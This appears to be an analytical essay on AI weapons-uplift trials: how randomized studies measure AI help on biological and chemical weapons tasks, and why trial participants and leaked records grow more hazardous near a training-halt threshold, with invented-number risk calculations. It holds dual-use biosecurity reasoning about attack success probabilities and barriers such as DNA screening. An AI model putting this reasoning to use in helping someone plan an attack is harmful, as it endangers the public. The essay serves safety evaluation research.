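# Why Weapons Uplift Trials Become More Hazardous as AI Models Near a Halt Threshold

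## What uplift trials measure and why a halt rule would rely on them

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with access to an AI model than without it. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers have run such trials on programming, legal work and customer service, as well as on tasks that matter for making biological or chemical weapons. The concern with the weapons tasks is that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might enable a person with little training to do work that normally takes years to learn.

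Governments and companies can attach consequences to the results of uplift trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people experienced in running such trials and report that decision-makers increasingly use the trials when deciding how to release and govern AI. The most drastic consequence would be to halt AI training once measured uplift passes an agreed level.

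"Uplift" still has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) records that the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful use by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. A halt rule for weapons risk needs to define uplift narrowly, as a gain in what people can do on weapons-related tasks.

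### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people and randomly assign them to two arms. The treated arm gets the model and the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task under the same conditions, and experts grade the work without knowing which arm it came from. Random assignment spreads prior skill and motivation across both arms, so a difference in grades too large to be explained by chance suggests that the model caused it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this design for weapons-related planning tasks, with experts rating each effort for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

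Analysts express the result using the success rate in each arm. Suppose 100 novices take part, 50 in each arm. If 5 succeed in the control arm and 10 succeed in the treated arm, the success rates are 10% and 20%.

- Difference in success rates: 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points.
- Risk ratio: 20% ÷ 10% = 2.

The term "risk ratio" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. In an uplift trial, the "risk" is the chance of succeeding at the task. It is useful to report both the ratio and the difference between the success rates. Rates of 1% and 2% give the same ratio as rates of 10% and 20%, but the model adds one success per hundred people instead of ten.

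In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio, U, because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because its denominator is then zero. They treat that case as U = ∞ and take it as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have at all.

Small samples make both figures imprecise. In the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, by the usual approximation, runs from about 0.7 to 5.4, so the results are consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that multiplies the success rate fivefold.

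A trial also understates uplift when control participants use AI, because this makes the two arms more alike. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), points out that search engines now contain AI features and that control participants can open a commercial chatbot at home.

### Questions, plans and laboratory work

Weapons uplift trials differ mainly in what participants do. In a question-answering trial, participants answer questions on a dangerous or closely related subject, and graders mark the answers. These trials are the quickest to run and the least like making a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues list one by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. It had 30 participants in groups of ten and found no significant effect.

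In a written-plan trial, participants draft a plan for obtaining, making or using a weapon, and nobody carries it out. The largest in the current literature is Amazon's, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned without the model and revised with it on a second day, another never had it, and another had it from the start. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. The weakness of any written-plan trial, as Gupta and colleagues concede, is that experts can only predict whether a plan would work, and nobody is allowed to test the prediction.

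Averages can also mislead when most plans fail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a biological weapons plan, some with an AI model named Beam and others with a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial therefore measured extra help over Kimi K3, not over the internet. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but only three people account for the difference, because 9 of the 10 Beam participants and 8 of the 10 Kimi K3 participants scored zero.

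In a laboratory trial, participants do the practical work, so the results also depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. In the group with LLM assistance, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the control group, a risk ratio of 0.79. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference, a risk ratio of 1.25, narrowly missed statistical significance.

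This result does not rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The treated arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, which a halt rule that counted only finished work would have missed.

Laboratory trials most closely resemble actual weapons development, and they cost the most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) adds that staff must watch participants directly throughout, both for safety and to collect data.

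### From a trial result to a halt

A halt threshold is the level of measured uplift at which a rule or agreement would require AI training to stop. A rule could in principle use cheaper tests, such as benchmarks, which put fixed questions to the model, or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke it into dangerous answers. Neither shows how much more a person could do with those answers than with a search engine. Hong and colleagues chose models with strong scores on biology benchmarks and still found no significant gain in completed laboratory work. A rule based on how much a model helps people therefore has to rely on trials that measure what people can do with it.

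If a trial's result will be compared with a threshold, its participants, task, measure and minimum effect size must be fixed in advance. Gupta and colleagues ran such a trial. For most domains, their participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. The goal in every scenario was serious harm. Uplift counted as "material" if some measure of plan quality improved by at least 10% of its range and the improvement was statistically significant, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Uplift was material only in the radiological domain. Amazon's team then changed the model's training and its content filters, ran the test again, and found the model below the threshold.

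Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. Gupta and colleagues guarded against false alarms with a Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence from each comparison when a study makes many of them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks. They consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they argue that a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety (for example, U ≥ 5). The choice of standard could decide whether a halt happens. Suppose a rule set the threshold at a risk ratio of 2. The best estimate for Hong and colleagues' core sequence, 0.79, is well below that, but the confidence interval reaches 2.62. Training could continue under a rule based on the best estimate, but not under one that requires the evidence to exclude a ratio of 2.

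A rule about training must also specify which version of the model to test. Safeguards can fail, and developers can change them between versions, so a test of what the model can do requires an unsafeguarded model, one with its refusals or its safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) switched off. Hong and colleagues gave their treated arm models without safety classifiers.

No binding international rule appears to require a halt to training based on an uplift trial, so the halt threshold is still a proposal. The closest equivalents in operation are companies' own thresholds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It describes most AI risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. According to Gupta and colleagues, the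 major developers' frameworks tie risk thresholds to deployment, so crossing one mainly affects a model's release, not whether training continues. Vaccaro and colleagues come closer to a public rule by proposing that regulators set uplift ratios that trigger mandatory review.

### The argument against testing near the threshold

The argument that these trials grow more hazardous as models improve also depends on the concept of an information hazard, which is a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information. A stolen plan may be of little use if it is full of errors, and Hong and colleagues found that current models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A model that gives more help will usually make fewer such mistakes.

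No author appears to have set the argument out whole. Reconstructed from its parts, it runs:

1. In an uplift trial, researchers give participants the very help whose effect they want to measure.
2. Near the halt threshold, that help is by definition dangerous.
3. The trial's records then contain knowledge that somebody could use.
4. So a trial is safe only while uplift is low, and it fails when it is most needed.

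Premise 1 follows from the trial design. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the treatment group received real assistance from the leading models of the day for eight weeks. Premise 2 holds if the halt threshold is the point where help becomes dangerous. A threshold with a safety margin would be lower, so a trial could approach it with less risk.

Premise 3 has the most published support, though most of it consists of precautions that researchers have taken or recommended. "Trial records" means everything a trial leaves behind, including task texts, transcripts, participants' protocols, grading guides and scores. Vaccaro and colleagues say that uplift experiments can "expose dual-use methods", meaning methods that serve harmful ends as well as legitimate ones, and they recommend registering study plans in repositories with controlled access. Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity, virology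 and national security experts weigh the risks of publishing before they released their results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a grading rubric designed not to become an information hazard. Paskov and colleagues observe that published trials often omit key details of their methods for safety reasons. These precautions show that researchers already regard some records as hazardous, but not how fast the hazard rises with uplift.

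Premise 4 is an inference from the other three, and the trials published so far barely test it. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, most of them biological, covering models up to late 2025. The available uplift ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5, below the fivefold uplift they give as an example of a safety concern. The lack of incidents at those levels is little evidence of how safe a trial at U = 5 would be.

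Because large human studies take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks and on models whose forecast passes a set level. This would save time and money, but most trial participants would then be using models already thought likely to help them do harm.

Four things could break the argument:

- **Harmless proxy tasks.** A proxy task is a safe task that needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. If it predicts dangerous performance well enough, researchers can measure the uplift without anyone practising the dangerous work.
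- **Vetting.** Checks on who may take part, or see the records, could keep dangerous help away from people inclined to use it.
- **Control of records.** If researchers can lock up or destroy what a trial produces, premise 3 may be true and still lead to no harm outside the trial.
- **Knowledge that is already public.** If the records only repeat what anyone can find, a leak adds little. The control arm has the internet too, however, so what the trial counts as uplift is the part that searching did not supply.

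## How the hazard grows with uplift, worked through in numbers

Premise 4 of the argument is that a trial is safe only while uplift is low. Testing this requires estimating how many successful attacks a trial might add, and how that estimate changes as the model improves.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm that AI models add in a year. It multiplies the number of attacks attempted by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success causes, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same comparison to single steps of an attack, estimating success separately for attackers with and without an LLM. The method also works for an uplift trial if the attempts counted are those of the trial's own participants.

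### The hazard from participants

The expected number of successful attacks that a trial adds through its participants is:

N × q × r × (p₁ − p₀)

- N is the number of people in the treated arm.
- q is the chance that any one of them later attempts an attack.
- r is the share of the model's help that a participant keeps as skill once access ends.
- p₀ is the probability that an attempt succeeds without the model.
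- p₁ is the probability that it succeeds with the model at hand.

The expected number of attempts is N × q. Someone who attempts an attack after the trial no longer has the model but keeps a share r of the uplift it gave. Their chance of success is therefore p₀ + r × (p₁ − p₀), compared with p₀ without the trial. The trial thus adds r × (p₁ − p₀) to each attempt's chance of success.

The example trial has 75 treated participants, q = 1 in 100,000, r = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.001. All four figures are invented for the arithmetic.

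- With a risk ratio of 1.4, p₁ is 0.0014. The trial adds 75 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.0004 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ expected successful attacks, or about one in 6.7 million.
- With a risk ratio of 10, p₁ is 0.01. The trial adds 75 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.009 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 300,000.

The second trial is about 22 times as hazardous as the first, even though it has the same number of participants and they are no more likely to attempt an attack. The gain equals p₀ × (U − 1), where U is the risk ratio, so the participant hazard rises in proportion to U − 1, with no sudden jump at the halt threshold. Premise 4 is right that the hazard grows with uplift, but whether a trial is "safe" at a given uplift depends on how much expected harm one will accept.

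That in turn depends on how bad an attack would be. If a successful attack killed a million people (again an invented figure), the two trials would add 0.15 and 3.4 expected deaths. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a 2001 attack that killed five people as the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. With a death toll of five, both figures would be close to zero. Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate the frequency or severity of biological attacks because there are too few past cases to check the estimates against.

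The chance of a later attempt, q, is just as hard to estimate. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), a method for scoring the danger of a model's biological instructions, uses the 30 mass murders recorded in 2017 as a proxy for the yearly rate of attempts. This is crude, since most people who set out to kill many others do not choose a biological weapon. According to Transformer's article, the US alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Over 25 years, that makes about 250,000 people with advanced training, and a q of 1 in 100,000 would predict two or three attempts among them. This suggests the illustrative value isn't absurdly low, although failed attempts can go unnoticed.

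But trial volunteers may not resemble biology graduates. A study that advertised for people to plan weapons attacks might attract some who were already interested in such attacks. If q were 1 in 1,000, the trial with a risk ratio of 10 would add 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ expected attacks, or about one attack per 3,000 such trials.

The trial's design also affects N. Amazon's trial tested revised plans as well as new ones, so Gupta and colleagues gave about 350 of their 527 participants access to the model. A plain two-arm trial of the same size would have given access to about 260.

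### Why a trial near the threshold needs more people

So far N has stayed at 75. But the closer a model is to a threshold, the more people researchers must recruit to tell clearly which side it is on.

Suppose 20% of the control arm succeeds at the trial's task, and the rule halts training if the model adds 20 percentage points or more. To show that a model's gain is below the threshold, the number of people each arm needs is approximately:

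n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [c(1 − c) + t(1 − t)] ÷ d²

Here c and t are the true success rates in the control and treated arms, and d is the distance between the true gain and the threshold. The value 1.645 is for a one-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of clearing a model whose gain is at the threshold. The value 1.282 is for 90% power, which is a 90% chance of clearing a model whose gain is d below the threshold. Because the formula divides by d squared, halving d roughly quadruples the number of people the trial needs.

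If the true gain is 5 points, t is 0.25 and d is 0.15, and each arm needs about 132 people. If the true gain is 15 points, t is 0.35 and d is 0.05, and each arm needs about 1,328. The table extends the same illustrative calculation past the threshold, where the trial has to show that the gain is above 20 points.

| True gain (points) | What the trial has to show | People per arm | Extra successes in the treated arm |
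|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below threshold | 132 | 7 |
| 10 | Below threshold | 317 | 32 |
| 15 | Below threshold | 1,328 | 199 |
| 25 | Above threshold | 1,396 | 349 |
| 35 | Above threshold | 155 | 54 |
| 50 | Above threshold | 35 | 18 |

The last column multiplies the number of treated people by the gain, which gives the expected number of participants who can do the task only because of the model. This number is about thirty times higher for a true gain of 15 points than for one of 5, because ten times as many people each gain three times as much. If success in a real attack rises in proportion to success at the trial's task, the participant hazard also rises about thirtyfold.

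Well past the threshold, the required sample size falls again. A trial of a model that adds 50 points needs only about 35 people per arm, so it confers less skill in total than a trial of a model that adds 15. But each treated participant gains more than three times as much, which matters if even one of them is dangerous.

Current trials are far too small to settle a close case by this standard. Even if a model gave no help, a trial would need about 69 people per arm to show that the gain was below 20 points. Gupta and colleagues had between 35 and 49 people per arm, although they compared graded scores, which usually requires fewer people than comparing counts of successes. Active Site, the organisation behind Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the trial had so few successes that one or two lucky participants could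 swing the result.

Anthropic has already come close to a threshold. It set a signal at twofold uplift for trials in which experts graded participants' laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, while Anthropic judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise. If the trials had instead compared success rates, and 20% of controls had succeeded, showing that a true ratio of 1.97 was below 2 would have taken about 95,000 people per arm.

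Nobody would run a trial that large, and researchers don't know the true gain when they decide how many people to recruit. They can keep the treated arm at 75 people and accept that a result near the threshold may be unclear. The participant hazard then grows only with uplift, as in the first calculation. The thirtyfold increase applies if researchers insist on a clear answer, and whether they should depends on how useful the answer would be.

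### The hazard from records

A trial also leaves records, which can reach people who never took part. The expected number of attacks that they add needs its own term:

L × M × g

L is the chance that the records leak, M is the number of readers who then attempt an attack, and g is how much the records raise each such reader's chance of success. As an illustration, let L be 1% and M be 10. Suppose the records provide half the uplift the model would, perhaps because a reader can't ask follow-up questions. With a risk ratio of 10, g is then 0.0045, and the records add 0.01 × 10 × 0.0045 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ expected successful attacks. This is about 130 times the participant hazard in the same trial.

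These inputs are guesses, so it is more useful to calculate the leak probability at which the two hazards are equal. With ten hostile readers, it is about 1 in 13,000. A research team that cannot guarantee a lower probability should probably worry more about its files than its participants.

N doesn't appear in this term. In the first calculation, 75 people were exposed to dangerous help, so at most 75 could misuse what they had learned. A leaked file has no such limit, because readers can copy it and others can find it years later. Recruiting fewer people may reduce the number of transcripts and the chance that one contains an unusually good plan. But a trial with ten participants still needs a task description and a grading guide, and those may be as informative as the ones from a trial with a thousand.

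The records hazard grows with uplift, through g, because a more helpful model leaves fewer mistakes in the records. If g grows in proportion to the model's help, raising the ratio from 1.4 to 10 makes the records about 22 times as hazardous, the same increase as for the participants.

### Ratios and absolute gains

A halt rule might use a risk ratio, but both hazard terms depend on the absolute gain, and a higher ratio can come with a smaller gain. Suppose a novice has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a model multiplies it by 100. The gain is about 0.0001. In the first illustrative trial, a ratio of only 1.4 gave a gain of 0.0004, four times as much, because the baseline was higher. If the baseline is zero, even a tiny gain makes the ratio infinite.

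The baseline also depends on who takes part. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that states and groups with similar resources may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose a novice's chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, a ratio of 10, and an expert team's rises from 20% to 25%, a ratio of 1.25. The team gains 5 percentage points, more than 50 times the novice's gain of 0.09. A trial with expert participants could therefore have a ratio near 1 and still be more hazardous than a novice trial with a much higher ratio, unless the experts were much less likely to misuse what they learned.

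In addition to their comparisons, Gupta and colleagues reported experts' estimates of how likely each plan written or revised with the model was to succeed. For the biological plans, the more sceptical panel's average was 7% for delivering the weapon and 2.6% for causing mass casualties. The corresponding figures for the radiological plans were 23% and 21%. Experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 19% of cases in every domain, although only the radiological domain showed material uplift. Good instruction alone is therefore weak evidence of uplift, since some participants could have done as well with a search engine.

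The 2.6% gives a rough check on the illustrative probabilities. If it were the true p₁ for an attack, and nobody could succeed without the model, the 75-person trial would add about 1 × 10⁻⁵ expected attacks, three times the figure for a ratio of 10. This estimate is too high, because the experts judged only written plans and some of the control group's plans would also have succeeded.

### Help that is already public

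The natural comparison for a halt decision is with the control arm, but the trial's hazard depends on what help participants could get elsewhere by the time they attempted an attack. If a publicly available model offered the same help by then, having taken part in the trial would make little difference.

Replacing p₀ in the formula with b, the chance of success using the best help already public, allows for this. In the illustrative trial with a ratio of 10, p₁ is 0.01. If public models bring b to 0.008, the remaining gain is 0.002 and the participant hazard falls from 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. If b equals p₁, the hazard falls to zero, even though the trial still measures a tenfold uplift over the internet. The same substitution applies to a reader of leaked records.

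Some companies' thresholds make such a gap likely. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. A model could cross that threshold while adding nothing to what people can already get from other models. A trial of such a model would produce an alarming result but add little risk.

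Help counts as "public" here only if people would find it and be able to use it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, told Transformer that asking a question and receiving a synthesised answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. That difference counts against the argument, made by early sceptics, that LLMs could not give bad actors anything that a search engine did not already offer. Scattered papers may therefore leave b close to p₀, while an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may raise b considerably.

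Evidence on how much help is openly available is better for specialised biology tools than for chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. These tools take expertise to use, so the figure is weak evidence of what a novice could do with an open-weight chatbot. Anterola and colleagues account for open weights by multiplying a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which can be higher for open-weight models than for developer-hosted ones. They describe the factor as a simplifying assumption and have not measured it.

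The participant hazard also depends on how soon an equally helpful open-weight model becomes available. Suppose a participant who is going to attempt an attack is equally likely to do so in any of the ten years after the trial. If such a model appears after one year, the trial affects only attempts in that first year, and the participant hazard falls by 90%.

The excuse that the help participants get in a trial will soon be public anyway is weakest when the halt works best. If the halt stops every developer, no equally helpful model appears, and the participants keep an advantage that the public never gets. The trial adds less risk if other developers carry on and release their models, but the halt then prevents less too.

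### Physical barriers

An attack succeeds only if several steps succeed in sequence, and the physical steps can keep p₁ low even when a model gives excellent advice. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%. She concludes that the overall odds would remain extremely low even with help on some of the steps.

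Whether that is reassuring depends on the steps the model does not help with. Suppose a model raises the chance of success on three of the seven steps from 50% to 90% and leaves the other four at 50%. The overall chance rises from 0.8% to 4.6%, a ratio of 5.8, which would be a serious gain. Now suppose the other four steps have only a 5% chance each. The ratio is still 5.8, but the overall chance rises from about 0.8 in a million to 4.6 in a million. Only the second case supports Olvera's conclusion, and a trial confined to the three improved steps would give the same result in both cases.

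The available evidence is closer to the second case. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Chan and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as internet-only controls on biology tasks done at a computer. Yet Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completed laboratory work. Bad advice may be part of the reason. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the trial's transcripts, which found that the LLMs were frequently wrong and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. More accurate models could remove the obstacle of bad advice even if users' manual skills did not improve.

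Screening of DNA orders is a barrier that governments can strengthen. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces the US move from voluntary checks towards rules and describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life-sciences funding to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). These suppliers must screen orders and verify customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

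In the hazard formula, screening lowers p₀ and p₁ together. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 goals that include screening by more than 80% of suppliers and correct identification of dangerous sequences by 90% of providers in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught. For an attacker with no alternative, both probabilities would fall by 72%, and so would the participant hazard. The risk ratio would not change, so a halt rule based on it would not reflect better screening.

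The reduction is smaller if the attacker has another way to complete the same stage. Anterola and colleagues note that some stages can be completed by alternative routes, and that a stage fails only if every route fails. With two independent routes that each have a 50% chance of success, the stage has a 75% chance. Blocking 90% of attempts on one route cuts that route's chance to 5%, but the stage still succeeds 52.5% of the time, which is a relative reduction of 30%.

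Anterola and colleagues judge that physical barriers still hold but are weakening as laboratory automation and better design tools take over work that used to need skilled people. Suppose automation raised p₀ tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, and the risk ratio stayed at 1.4. The illustrative 75-person trial would then add 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ expected attacks instead of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A research team could therefore repeat last year's trial and measure the same ratio, but run ten times the risk.

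## What participants learn and keep

The participant hazard depends on r, the share of a model's help that a person keeps as skill once access ends. The calculations so far used an invented value of 0.5. Participants keep most of the uplift if the true value is close to one, but if it is close to zero, the model makes them only slightly more dangerous, however large the measured uplift.

Uplift trials measure what people can do while they have the model, so they give little direct evidence about r. Laboratory trials are still informative, because participants spend days or weeks on practical work and researchers record how far each one gets.

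### The Active Site trial

The largest public laboratory trial appears to be the one Hong and colleagues ran for Active Site between June and August 2025. Its 77 treated participants and 76 controls each had up to 156 hours in an equipped laboratory. Staff gave them a goal for each of the five tasks, but they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked.

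The treated arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and received new models as the companies released them. The control arm could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Neither arm could use the trial's devices outside the sessions, and the rules barred participants from studying the tasks at home.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues report differences and ratios for the individual tasks, and most of the success rates below are calculated from these.

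| Task | Control arm | Treated arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

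Every interval includes 1, so none of these results is clear evidence that the models helped. After the trial, having seen how few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single analysis. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the analysis rests on sound assumptions. The estimated probability that the models helped at all was 85.5%. Because Hong and colleagues chose this method after seeing those low completion numbers, it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

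Members of the treated arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control arm.

### What the control arm learned

Five of the nine people who completed the core sequence were in the control arm. In that arm, 42 of 76 people learned to grow cells to the required standard, a skill biologists usually learn from a mentor. Control participants who mastered measuring small volumes typically took eight attempts. They learned by repetition, with equipment, materials and time that the trial supplied.

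Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination, better than text does. If so, some of the most useful teaching in the trial came from publicly available videos.

The hazard formula omits this learning because it includes only what the model adds. Let s be the increase in an attacker's chance of success from practice alone. A laboratory trial then adds another term, the number of participants across both arms × q × s, where q is again the chance of a later attempt.

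If the earlier example of 75 treated participants also has 75 controls, and practice adds 0.001 to each person's chance of success (again an invented figure), then practice adds 150 × 0.00001 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ expected successful attacks. With a risk ratio of 1.4, the help that participants keep from the model adds only a tenth as much, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a ratio of 10, it adds 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Counting both effects, the trial with the more helpful model is about 3 times as hazardous as the other, compared with 22 times in the earlier calculation.

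So a laboratory trial carries some hazard even if the model gives no help, which premise 4 of the argument overlooks. The hazard from practice is probably small when the tasks are ordinary. University courses teach these techniques to many students every year, and a person who wanted to learn them could enrol. Completing the core sequence also leaves a participant far from able to run such a project alone, because Hong and colleagues had already set up the laboratory, bought the materials, simplified the DNA task and divided the work into separate pieces.

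### What the planners expected

The low uplift surprised the people who ran the trial. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the treated arm, a risk ratio of about 2.1. A companion survey of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%, a slightly higher ratio. Under the planning assumptions, about 31 treated participants would have completed the sequence, roughly 17 more than at the assumed control rate, but only four did.

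Hong and colleagues ran their trial even though they expected the models to double the success rate. The trial's safety therefore can't have depended on the models being unhelpful, and had to come mainly from the choice of harmless materials. The planners judged a trial with substantial uplift acceptable, which is some evidence against premise 4. That evidence is weaker for trials where a model would multiply success tenfold, or where only a dangerous material could represent the task.

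The trial also did not measure r. The last follow-up was on 22 August 2025, the final day of laboratory work, and the treated arm had access to models until then. Nobody knows whether a treated participant could have grown cells without them the next day, or whether anyone in either arm could still do it a year later. One extra session without models would have answered the first question with little extra work.

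### A second attempt at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin, in about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

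Participants who failed could try again. The paper gives final totals of four out of five in the treated arm and three out of five in the control arm, so the second attempt would have halved the gap from 40 percentage points to 20. But it also reports that only one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the control total two out of five and leave the gap at 40 points. With only ten participants, one person's result determines whether practice appears to make up for the lack of a model.

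Specialists also helped participants who were stuck, so the second attempts reflect human advice as well as practice. The trial is therefore a poor measure of uplift, though it may fairly represent how people learn laboratory work, since they usually ask someone for help. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio was little help with equipment, and repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

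The paper recommends that future trials divide the work into segments and let each participant attempt every segment, even after failing the one before. This would show more precisely where a model helps. Participants would also learn more, because they would all practice every segment, including ones that many of them would otherwise never have reached.

### Good answers with little learning

Uplift is much larger when the work consists of answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Chan and colleagues quote this trial's odds ratio of 4.16, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without a model. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without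 models to over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts with only the internet scored 22.2%, and novices without models scored 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that the assisted novices' answers often contained text written by the models, so the scores can't show that these novices had become better virologists than the experts. The models also frequently scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%.

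A participant who pastes in a model's answer may score well and learn almost nothing. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that deference may raise measured uplift while lowering r. But participants had a better chance of learning something if they tried to verify what the models told them, as 83.1% of treated participants did, or rated conceptual explanations as the most useful form of help, as 35% did.

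Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without models, which gives a further hint about how much they learned. If they had learned much from the assisted tasks, their unassisted scores should have risen, and the measured uplift would have shrunk. The unassisted virology score was only 5.1%, so any such effect was probably small, although the assisted and unassisted questions may have required different knowledge.

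### Performance after the model is withdrawn

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give people an AI model, take it away and test them again. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. It ran in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 and got grades 48% higher than students without it. When the chatbot was taken away, that group did 17% worse than students who had never had it.

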